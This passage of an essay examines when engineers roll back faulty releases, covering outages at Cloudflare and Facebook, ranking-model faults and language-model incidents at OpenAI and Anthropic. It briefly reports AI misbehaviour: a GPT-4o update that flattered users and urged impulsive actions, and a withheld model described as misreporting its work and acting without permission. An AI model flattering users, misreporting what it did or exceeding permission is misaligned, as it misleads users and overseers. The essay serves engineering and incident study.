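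They had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. Because there were none, it returned an error for every affected website. The bug had been in the code for years. The switch also relied on a configuration system that reached every server within seconds, so no canary could limit the damage. The outage began at 08:47, automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers reversed the change at 09:11. Service was back a minute later.

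Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes Cloudflare as "burned by a system designed to improve reliability". Undoing the change ended the outage, so the case is not an argument against rollback. The mistake was to use a fast, worldwide control when nothing was urgent. The testing tool had no effect on customers, so h was close to zero and even a small risk from the switch was too much. Cloudflare then froze changes to its network while it improved its rollback systems, and declared a company-wide programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small".

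### The case for fixing forward

Some engineers regard a full rollback as a last resort. *You can't have a rollback button*, an essay on running websites, argues that a live site can't return to an old version because a rollback restores only the code, not the databases, caches and users' browsers that also make up the site's current state. In the essay's example, a faulty new version of a program overwrites a number in a cache, which holds recently used data, with the letter x and crashes. After a rollback, the old version crashes too because the x is still there. The essay's remedy is new code that recognises the bad value and replaces it.

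One engineer Sillito and Kutomi interviewed had almost the same experience. He correctly suspected a release and started to roll it back, but bad data in the cache made the old version look faulty too. He wasn't confident enough to ignore the errors, so he abandoned the rollback, and the incident lasted until the team deployed a fix. But neither case rules out rollback. In the essay's example, clearing the cache after the rollback would have been enough, because the database still held the correct number. The engineer might also have succeeded if he had known to expect leftover errors.

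The essay also claims, without data, that a prominent rollback button encourages developers to take foolish risks and makes people in a panic more likely to press it carelessly. More practically, it objects that a release may contain many changes, and nobody can check during an emergency whether all of them are safe to reverse. One of Sillito and Kutomi's interviewees raised the same concern, saying that a rollback was "safe and easy" because the release contained a single change, and that a bunch of other changes would have made it more difficult.

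AI coding tools strengthen this objection because they increase the number of changes that a rollback would remove. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem". A pull request is a change that a programmer submits for review. They recommend using feature flags and having AI systems write and release a small patch that leaves the other changes in place.

In the decision rule, c grows with every useful change that a rollback would remove, and losing a security patch could make c larger than h. Faster repairs reduce D, and the table shows that cutting D to 15 minutes would raise the threshold to 0.72 even if c stayed the same. Fixing forward would then often be the better choice. However, Papapanagiotou and colleagues propose these automatic patches as something Google must adopt, and they report no results from using them.

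Hilton's 2017 warning about hurried patches applies only partly to AI. A language model doesn't write worse code because a manager is standing nearby, though the engineer who approves its patch may well check it less carefully. A hurried patch still skips the usual tests, whoever writes it. *Keep incidents boring* adds that faulty code often contains more than one bug, so one patch leads to another and the engineer becomes committed to making the feature work.

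Testing also limits how far AI can reduce D. GitLab's release process took six hours, and a model that wrote the repair instantly would not have shortened it. A team that skipped the canary release would be taking the risk that Hilton warned about. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect today's bake times to become a bottleneck and want automated checks that evaluate a release much faster. How often fixing forward is the better choice will depend on those checks at least as much as on how quickly AI writes code.

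Engineers can also reverse only the faulty change and release everything else again. At Google, they can create such a reversal with one command or a button in the code review system, where they are prompted for a reason, according to jmmv.dev's *Don't rollback rollbacks* (2018). This keeps other people's fixes, and the reversal is easier to check than new code because it only removes something. *You can't have a rollback button* also recommends this, as a form of fixing forward. But the engineer has to know which change to reverse, and the result is still a new combination of code that needs its own release. If customers are suffering and the last good version is only a few changes old, a full rollback is usually faster, and the team can find the faulty change once service is back.

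## Do these norms work for ranking and recommendation models?

The invented shop uses a ranking model to pick products for each visitor. A training program learns from past clicks and purchases and stores the result in a large file of numbers, the model. A serving program uses that file to score products and shows the highest-scoring products first. If a new model turns out badly, engineers can reinstall last week's file much as they would reinstall last week's checkout software, but it is harder to know when to do so and what else to restore with it.

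### Ordinary faults around the model

Many failures in such systems have nothing to do with machine learning. Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, examined almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that collects data, trains models and delivers them to servers. Huyen (2022), in *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, reports that 60 of the 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typically, a scheduler made a mistake or a program joined data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon, in *Demystifying ML in Production*, puts the share "inherent to ML" at 30 per cent, a little below the 37.5 per cent implied by Huyen's count.

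Rolling back first works as well for such faults as for any other software fault. But these figures come from a single pipeline and probably understate the trouble that models cause, because an outage gets a postmortem only if somebody notices it, and a model that has become slightly worse is easy to miss.

Cloudflare had an outage of the ordinary kind on 18 November 2025, less than three weeks before the one that began with a kill switch. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. A file lists the model's inputs, which engineers call features (they have nothing to do with feature flags). Because attackers change tactics quickly, Cloudflare regenerates the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network. A change to database permissions made the query behind the file return many inputs twice. The file then exceeded a limit of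 200 inputs in the software that reads it, and that software crashed. Cloudflare (2025) published this timeline:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic begins to fail |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services to an older version of the software, which reduces the harm |
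| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger and work on restoring an earlier one |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and finish testing the old one |
| 14:30 | The old file is live worldwide and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

Engineers took two hours to identify the file as the cause because the fault was intermittent. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, also went down. Once they had identified the file, they restored the old version in less than an hour without first repairing the query. But they had to stop the automatic production of new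 files, because another bad one could have replaced the restored file within minutes.

The same file also affected customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which returned no errors but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away many real visitors. An alert that counts error messages would have missed this failure.

### Deciding what to restore

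The checkout team had one release to reverse, but the parts of a ranking system change on separate schedules. In *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* (the work of running machine-learning systems), Murphy and Underwood (2025) argue that the relationship between the serving program, model and data makes it hard to decide what to revert and how. The serving program is usually such a thin layer around the model that replacing it achieves little. In McGlohon's diagram of a Google platform, work passes through data preparation, training and serving. Programs, configuration and data can all change at each stage, so there are nine places to look for the cause of a bad ranking.

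Suppose the invented shop's data program starts recording prices in pence instead of pounds, and the model that trains overnight learns from the new figures. If the engineer restores only yesterday's model, it will read prices in pence as pounds and treat every item as far too expensive. If she restores only the data program, the new model will read prices in pounds as pence and treat every item as far too cheap. She has to roll both back together, then remove the bad records before the next model trains on them.

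Rolling back to an older model helps with only some types of fault. Singh (2023), who leads work on machine learning reliability in Meta's ads business, lists several. One is a bad snapshot, a damaged or poorly trained copy of the model, and restoring the previous snapshot fixes it. Another is a stale model, which has gone too long without new data, and an older snapshot would be even more out of date. In other cases, an input goes missing for many users or its values shift, and the previous model would receive the same faulty inputs.

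The previous model may also be very recent. Meta (2025) reports that some parts of its ranking models benefit from updates with no delay, while others can wait tens of minutes. If bad data began to arrive at noon and someone notices at three, the last dozen snapshots may all have been trained on it. The engineer needs to know when the bad data began and choose a snapshot from before then.

Another difficulty is that users' reactions become training data. Huyen describes two songs that a model rates almost equally. The one ranked slightly higher gets more clicks, so the model ranks it higher still, until the gap is large. A faulty ranking can start the same process, and restoring the old model doesn't erase the clicks the faulty one produced.

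Before a new model snapshot serves any traffic, Meta's Snapshot Validator tests it on data the model did not train on and determines whether it can go live. Meta (2024) credits the tool with reducing snapshot corruption by 74 per cent in two years and says it protects more than 90 per cent of its ads ranking models. Such a test can catch a damaged snapshot before release, but it is less likely to catch a model that scores well on stored data and then leads real users to behave differently.

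An engineer also needs some idea of whether a recent change is to blame. In 2023 Meta's ads system received thousands of changes a day, according to Meta (2023), so the latest one was seldom the obvious cause. Underwood, who founded Google's reliability team for machine learning, offers a rule of thumb in the Google podcast episode *The One With AI and Todd Underwood*. If a brand-new model is terrible, its developers should take it back. If a model has worked for weeks without changes and then fails along with five others, the cause is probably in the system they share. In the decision rule, p is high for the model in the first case and low in the second.

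### A fault that follows no change

Sometimes nothing in the software has changed. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021), a fable based on a real outage, describes an online yarn shop that uses models to rank search results and suggest products. On an unusually warm spring day, customer support tells Gabi, a machine-learning engineer, that people have been seeing "weird" search results for several days, and finance tells her that revenue is down by a fair amount. No automatic alert has gone off.

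Gabi finds that the model's configuration is stable, that it has trained on recent data, and that the servers report no errors. She and a colleague then compare 100,000 searches from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier and find that the searches have changed. Warm weather has made customers want lighter yarn, and the shop's best supplier of it has sold out of almost everything. The model can't recommend products the shop doesn't have, so it suggests odd substitutes, and revenue falls because customers can't buy what they want.

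Rolling back would have made no difference, because the yarn would have been out of stock whichever model was running. Buying yarn from another supplier would have helped, but that is a decision for the retail managers. Diagnosis was also slower than for a crash, because Gabi had to talk to support, finance, the model's developers, reliability engineers and retail managers. Reading customers' searches raises privacy problems that need their own controls. Underwood concludes that the public is often the first to detect an incident because model quality is so hard to monitor.

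### Small losses take a long time to detect

Engineers can estimate how many users they need to detect a fault by comparing a group on the new version with a group on the old one. A standard approximation for the number of users in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' rates (of errors or purchases, for example), not the probability in the decision rule, and d is the difference between the rates. With this many users, the comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d, and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 is the standard statistical value for the 5 per cent and 0.84 is the value for the 80 per cent.

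Suppose a new version raises the share of users who see an error from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Then p is 0.0055, d is 0.009, and each group needs about 1,100 users. A site with 100,000 new users a day, split evenly between the versions, would have enough users in about half an hour.

Now suppose that 3 per cent of users normally buy something and a new ranking model cuts purchases by 1 per cent, so that 2.97 per cent buy. Detecting that difference of 0.03 percentage points requires about 5.15 million users in each group, which the same site would take 103 days to collect. On sales of $100 million a year, the fault would cost about $1 million a year, and for more than three months nobody could be confident that it existed.

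An even split gives the fastest result, but it exposes half the users to the fault. If a canary release gives the new model only 1 per cent of the traffic, the large comparison group slightly reduces the number of users the canary group needs, but it still needs about 2.6 million. At 1,000 a day, that would take seven years. A canary can still catch a severe fault. An evenly split test would show a 10 per cent fall in purchases in about a day.

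The largest platforms have enough users to finish such a comparison in hours, but they face a different delay because users take time to change their habits. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects methods that technology companies use, describes the typical problem as using seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a ranking change will affect the number of daily users over six months. Small weekly differences compound over that time. If 90 per cent of users return each week under the old ranking and 89 per cent under the new one, the new ranking has kept about 1 per cent fewer users after one week and 25 per cent fewer after 26 weeks.

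A test may even favour the worse model. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) presents a simulation in which a new algorithm keeps more of one group of users and loses more of another. The number of users rises at first, so the test counts as a success, but in the long run the number falls permanently. This theoretical result doesn't show how often real tests mislead. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (2023) reports that on a real podcast service, a change to the ranking of one shelf in the app increased podcast listening by 1.7 per cent by the eighth week. Early measurements can severely underestimate such effects, according to the paper. If harm develops as slowly as this benefit did, a faulty release may be in use for two months before anyone suspects a problem.

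Murphy and Underwood point out that firms commonly run several models at once, which can influence one another and leave no stable baseline for comparison. If the shop improves its search ranking, visitors may find what they want sooner and click on fewer recommendations. The recommendation model's figures would then fall even though nobody had changed it. Murphy and Underwood add that users' behaviour changes over time, so a canary may have to run for so long that it delays later releases. Automation is likely to increase the number of simultaneous tests. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), for example, mentions an AI agent that independently designs, runs and analyses experiments on the company's ads ranking models.

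In shadow mode, a new model makes predictions on live requests, but users see only the old model's results. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2022), an interview study of 18 engineers who run models in production, explains that shadow mode can't properly evaluate a recommender because users can't respond to recommendations they don't see.

Two of those engineers said that feedback on recommendations is nearly immediate, because a user either clicks or doesn't. This is true of each recommendation, so a complete breakdown shows up quickly, but a small decline can be detected only over millions of clicks. Making the alerts more sensitive has a drawback, because an engineer who worked on recommender systems already ignored most alerts and judged that 90 per cent needed no immediate action.

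### When the old model earns less

Even an engineer who has detected a fault may gain little from a rollback. The rule derived earlier is to roll back first if p exceeds c/h + r/D. For the checkout, c was small because the old version did nearly everything the new one did. A firm usually releases a new ranking model because it earns more, so rolling back gives up that income, which raises c.

Suppose a large shop earns $1,000 a minute when its new model works. A fault reduces this to $950, and the old model would earn $970. The fault then costs $50 a minute (h) and running the old model costs $30 a minute (c), so c/h is 0.6. If loading the old model and its matching data onto all the servers takes 40 minutes (r), and diagnosis and repair take 120 (D), r/D is 0.33. The threshold is 0.93, so the engineer should roll back first only if she is almost certain that the new model is to blame.

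Being certain that a rollback would work would not save her much either. The rollback would cost $5,600 ($2,000 while it ran and $3,600 in lower earnings afterwards), compared with $6,000 for diagnosing first. If there were only an even chance that the model was at fault, rolling back would cost $8,600 on average.

A team can lower the threshold by keeping the old model loaded. If switching took two minutes, the threshold would fall to about 0.62. It can't fall below 0.6 unless the old model earns more or the fault is worse. For a fault that halves the shop's income, h is $500, c/h is 0.06, and the threshold is 0.39 with a slow rollback and about 0.08 with a quick one. Rolling back first is therefore still good advice when a ranking model fails badly, but the case for it is weakest for small losses, which are also the hardest to detect.

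The calculation works only if c and h are in the same unit. Here both are in dollars, which is reasonable if the fault only recommends the wrong yarn. But if it spreads posts that frighten or mislead people, most of the harm doesn't appear in the firm's accounts. The fault might even raise revenue. In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that people engage more with posts that come closer to breaking Facebook's rules. If a fault promoted such posts, h measured in revenue could be zero or negative, and the rule would never favour a rollback that cost anything.

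Somebody has to put a price on the harm to users before the rule can be applied to such a fault. If the shop's managers valued it at $250 a minute, h would rise from $50 to $300, and the threshold with the slow rollback would fall from 0.93 to 0.43. An engineer who thought the new model was more likely than not at fault should then roll back, whereas at the 0.93 threshold she would need to be much surer. The $250 is a judgement about how much users matter, and an on-call engineer is badly placed to make it during a night-time incident.

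### Facebook's ranking failure, 2021–2022

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook normally demotes posts that it considers harmful but does not delete, ranking them lower so that fewer people see them. This demotion had stopped working properly. According to an internal report described in The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), views of accounts that had repeatedly spread misinformation rose by as much as 30 per cent worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022.

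The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Facebook classed it as a level-one event, the second-highest level. Its parent company, Meta, confirmed the incident, but its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company had detected inconsistent demotion on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal metrics. He attributed the problem to a software bug that he said had no meaningful long-term effect on those metrics. He also said that very few posts are eligible for promotion or demotion, but Carpenter (2022) observes in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage* that he gave no data to support this.

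Both descriptions may be accurate. If the affected accounts normally received 0.1 per cent of views, a 30 per cent rise would take them to 0.13 per cent. That is a small share of the feed but still a very large number of views on a service of Facebook's size. "Half of all views" refers to views that the fault could have affected, not views of harmful posts. Without the underlying numbers, outsiders can't tell how much harm the fault did.

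An ordinary rollback would have been difficult. The bug had entered the system in 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years, so the last version without it was long out of date. Reversing the changes made in October 2021 might have removed whatever triggered the bug, if engineers could have identified them. Facebook could still delete posts, so in principle it could have used a cruder mitigation and hidden those that fact-checkers had already marked as false until demotion worked again. That would have suppressed posts that its own rules allowed, and the company would have had to decide that five months of extra misinformation was worse.

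### Fallbacks and holdout groups

With a fallback such as the invented shop's list of best-sellers, nobody has to work out which part to restore, because the list works whether the fault is in the model, the serving program or the data about each visitor. A list compiled the day before will also work if today's data fails. It would not have helped the yarn shop, where the best-sellers were out of stock.

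Six of the 18 engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed replaced bad models with older, simpler or retrained ones. One of them, who worked on recommender systems at a large company, thought it important to keep some model running even if the team "switched to a less economic model and had to just cut the losses". A manager in advertising said that if the main model's performance drops while a second model, which the team uses for calibration, stays within a set range, the second one takes over until someone repairs the first. This approach requires engineers to keep track of many versions, and every false alarm that triggers a switch gives users worse results.

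A holdout group is a small random share of users, perhaps 1 per cent, whom the firm always keeps on an older ranking while everyone else gets the new one. Firms do this mainly to measure long-term effects, but it also helps in an incident. Engineers know the old ranking works because it is running on real traffic. The difference in income between the two groups gives them an estimate of c, which they would otherwise have to guess. If sales fall in both groups together, the cause is probably something they share, such as the weather or a sold-out supplier, and Gabi could have ruled out the new model without reading anyone's searches.

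*Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) proposes two further uses for the holdout. Engineers can retrain a model on holdout data, which is less affected by the model's own choices, and retire the model when the holdout shows it no longer adds value. The old ranking needs retraining too, because a frozen copy would become stale and make the new one look better than it is.

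A small holdout has the same statistical limits as a small canary, and will show a large difference long before it shows a 1 per cent difference. *SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, reports that most long-term holdouts run for a long time and end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them only for a clear purpose, such as checking whether a large early gain lasts. Another clear purpose would be to know c before an incident and have a working model to return to. For the shop that earns $1,000 a minute with its new model and $970 with the old one, a 1 per cent holdout would cost 30 cents a minute, or about $158,000 a year.

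## Do they work for large language models?

A large language model writes text one piece (a token) at a time, calculating how likely each possible next token is and then picking one. Most of its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A firm can adjust that behaviour without retraining through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before every conversation. The answers also depend on the serving software, which spreads the calculation over many chips and picks the tokens. Engineers can return the weights, the system prompt or the serving software to an earlier version. But as with a ranking model, the system's answers may get worse while it still responds to every request without an error message.

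### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

The best-known rollback of a language model was in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as they had intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable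 and avoid new problems.

OpenAI restored the old version first, as Hilton recommends, and on 2 May it could still offer only an early assessment of the cause. A day is a long time for a rollback, but retraining would have taken much longer. If a corrected model had needed three weeks of training and testing, r/D in the decision rule would have been 1/21, or about 0.05. Since the update was almost certainly to blame, rolling back was the better choice unless losing the update's improvements did nearly as much harm as the sycophancy. The rollback could not withdraw the advice users had already received.

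### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI adjusts a trained model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings probably made the problem worse.

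Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test comparing the update with the old version on a small number of users. It looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. The model had been trained with the new reward signal to win much the same reactions, so the test was likely to favour the update. After the rollback, OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

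No test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said this one felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and good figures, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

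OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgement. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first statement thin but compared its second to a good outage postmortem.

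In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes pushed ahead with a task without asking permission. It was also better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, so cancelling meant giving up that improvement. But internal tests had found these faults, so the case did not test the harder part of the 2025 promise, which is to block a launch when the tests look good and only the testers are uneasy.

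### Incidents at Microsoft

Most incidents in AI services are more ordinary than sycophancy. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* covers Microsoft's services from June 2020 to February 2024, when many of them were new. In half of the severe incidents, the service was slow or failing. Another 35.7 per cent were failed deployments, for example of a customer's own version of a model or the computing resources it needed. Only 14.5 per cent involved bad output from a model that seemed to be working.

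Rolling back code or software libraries ended 8.9 per cent of the severe incidents, and rolling back configurations ended 6.3 per cent, for a total of 15.2 per cent. New code ended only 7.6 per cent, although bugs in code had caused 21.5 per cent. According to the study, writing a fix and taking it through the release process takes too long. Improvised measures, such as blocking a single abusive user, ended 22.4 per cent, and 19.7 per cent cleared up by themselves.

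People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7 per cent in Microsoft's other cloud services. Bad output is hard for a monitor to recognise, so users often reported it. The monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0 per cent against 3.8 per cent. But 45.9 per cent of the AI services were still in development or preview, so some of the difference may be due to their being new rather than to their use of language models.

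Mitigation took 1.12 time units on average, compared with 0.65 for other services, or about 1.7 times as long. The study omits the real numbers because of company policy, and a unit might be an hour or a day, so outsiders can't tell how long customers waited or use the figures to estimate D. The study also omits the number of severe incidents, so readers can't tell how much the 15.2 per cent might vary by chance. The averages don't show whether a rollback would have shortened the incidents that engineers ended in other ways.

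### Faults in the software around the model

A model's answers can get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software that runs its Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three more faults, which affected Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and two related products.

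| Fault | Began | Ended | Days | How engineers ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4–18 September | 30–44 | New code |
| Stray characters appeared in answers | 25 August 2025 | 28 August–2 September | 3–8 | Rollback |
| The likeliest token disappeared | 25–26 August 2025 | 4–12 September | 9–18 | Rollback, then new code |
| The model reasoned less by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 | Reversal |
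| The model lost its earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 | New code |
| A prompt demanded short answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 | Reversal |

The ranges are there because some faults ended on different dates for different models or platforms. Engineers ended four of the six faults by restoring earlier code or settings, a much higher share than at Microsoft. But each of the six followed a change Anthropic made, whereas Microsoft's incidents included hardware failures and customers' mistakes.

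The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change increased the share. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16 per cent. After one request reached a wrong server, the user's next request was likely to go there too, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Reversing that change would probably have removed most of the harm, though the original error would have remained.

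In December 2024 engineers found that the most likely next token sometimes dropped out of the calculation, and they added a workaround. The token dropped out because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and could give different results for which token was most likely. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second bug. A fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Engineers rolled back the August change on the models that showed this fault, and also on Sonnet 4, where they could not reproduce it. Under Hilton's standard of reasonable suspicion, the Sonnet 4 rollback was the right decision. They later replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

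Anthropic had released changes to small groups first and run its usual tests, but these did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

The longest of the 2026 faults came from a deliberate change. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium because the program sometimes reasoned for so long that it seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first tried to make the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, and the company restored the old default after 34 days.

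Meanwhile, a change meant to save users money introduced a bug. The program was supposed to discard the model's older reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead, it did so at every later turn, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code along with the related code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

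The last fault was a line in the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had found no problem. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop in performance. A drop this small is easy to miss because detecting it takes many tasks. If a model passes half the tasks in a test, detecting a fall of three percentage points takes about 4,400 tasks for each version, though fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks.

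Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It has also promised gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might make the model less capable, and more of its staff will use the public version of the tool.

Faults that stop the service are much shorter. On 25 July 2026 a configuration update disrupted the system that logs users in to ChatGPT and other products, causing outages of about 51 and 34 minutes, according to a status report from OpenAI (2026). The six faults at Anthropic lasted between three days and six weeks, mostly because the company was slow to recognise them or find their causes.

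### When there is no good version to restore

Rolling back a model's weights helps only if an earlier version lacks the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault that spread through several generations of models. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent. The word became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced it to an optional personality called "Nerdy". This personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per answer as it did in the rest of ChatGPT's answers.

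A reward signal meant to encourage the nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied it only when training that personality, but the habit spread to the model's other answers. Some of these then became training examples, which strengthened the habit.

OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Rolling back to GPT-5.4 would have lost a generation of improvements, and GPT-5.4 also mentioned goblins. OpenAI instead added an instruction to its programming tool that told GPT-5.5 to avoid mentioning them. This suppressed the habit without removing it, and users could delete the instruction. That hardly matters for goblins, but a dangerous habit would need a more reliable fix.

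Even when the older model is better in one respect, its other weaknesses may rule out a rollback. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* reports that in January 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had "screwed up" GPT-5.2's writing after putting most of its effort into reasoning and coding. He promised that later versions would write better. A rollback would have taken the improved reasoning and coding away from everyone, so c was high. Offering the older model as an option would have done less harm, because only people who preferred its writing would have used it.

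### Customers who don't control the version

Many firms build products on a model that another company runs. Suppose the invented shop answers customers' questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. Its program sends each question to OpenAI through an application programming interface (API) and specifies which model should answer. The shop can request a dated version, gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, or use the general name, gpt-5-mini, and let OpenAI choose the version. With the dated name, the shop can test a newer model on a few questions and go back if the answers are worse.

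It can do this only while OpenAI keeps the old version running. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that both the general name and the dated one would stop working on 11 December. In *Clarification needed*, a developer asks on OpenAI's forum whether the general name will keep working after the dated one stops, and whether switching to it is a safe way to migrate. OpenAI's list of retirements includes both names, so a program that switched would still fail on 11 December.

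OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, while preview models may get only two weeks. It can retire any model sooner for safety or legal reasons. The dated versions of GPT-4o still available to developers got three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. A version that a customer has adapted with its own training data is retired with the underlying model. OpenAI recommends running typical requests through both models before switching, but a customer who discovers a problem after the shutdown date can't roll back and has to fix it on the new model.

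Customers who reach the same models through another company's cloud must follow a second timetable. Intertwinesys' *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a service that tracks such notices, lists automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o installations on Microsoft's cloud from 9 March 2026, about three weeks before their retirement. In February, a customer asked on Microsoft's forum whether the retirement there would follow OpenAI's, because he needed to switch before his production system went down (Patel, 2026, in *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*).

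Even a model name that includes a date keeps only the weights the same, not the software that serves them. In the August 2025 trouble with Claude Opus 4.1 that Willison reported on, faulty serving software made some answers worse for 56.5 hours, though the model's version had not changed. Customers could not roll that software back. Those with an account on Amazon's or Google's cloud could have sent their requests there instead, because the fault that put stray characters in answers did not affect either platform.

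GitHub, which offers programmers a choice of AI models, was in the same position on 20 July 2026, when requests to GPT-5.3 Codex began to fail. GitHub's *Disruption with GPT 5.3 Codex* (2026) describes how the company watched for signs of recovery at its supplier and waited for confirmation from the supplier that the problem was over. An on-call engineer at GitHub might have full authority to order a rollback but have nothing to roll back.

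### Users who want to keep a model

Users can also make a model hard to withdraw. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to the older model and protested. OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and restored the model for paying subscribers. The company later said that some of them preferred its warmth and others needed more time to move their work. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal (ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*).

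This was a kind of rollback, although users had demanded it and no system had failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, so some users were asking for a trait that OpenAI had tried to reduce. This complicates the lesson of the April rollback, which removed an update that had been live for only a few days and that few people can have come to depend on. If the update had run for a year, c would have included the distress of users who had built habits around it, and OpenAI might have found the decision much harder.

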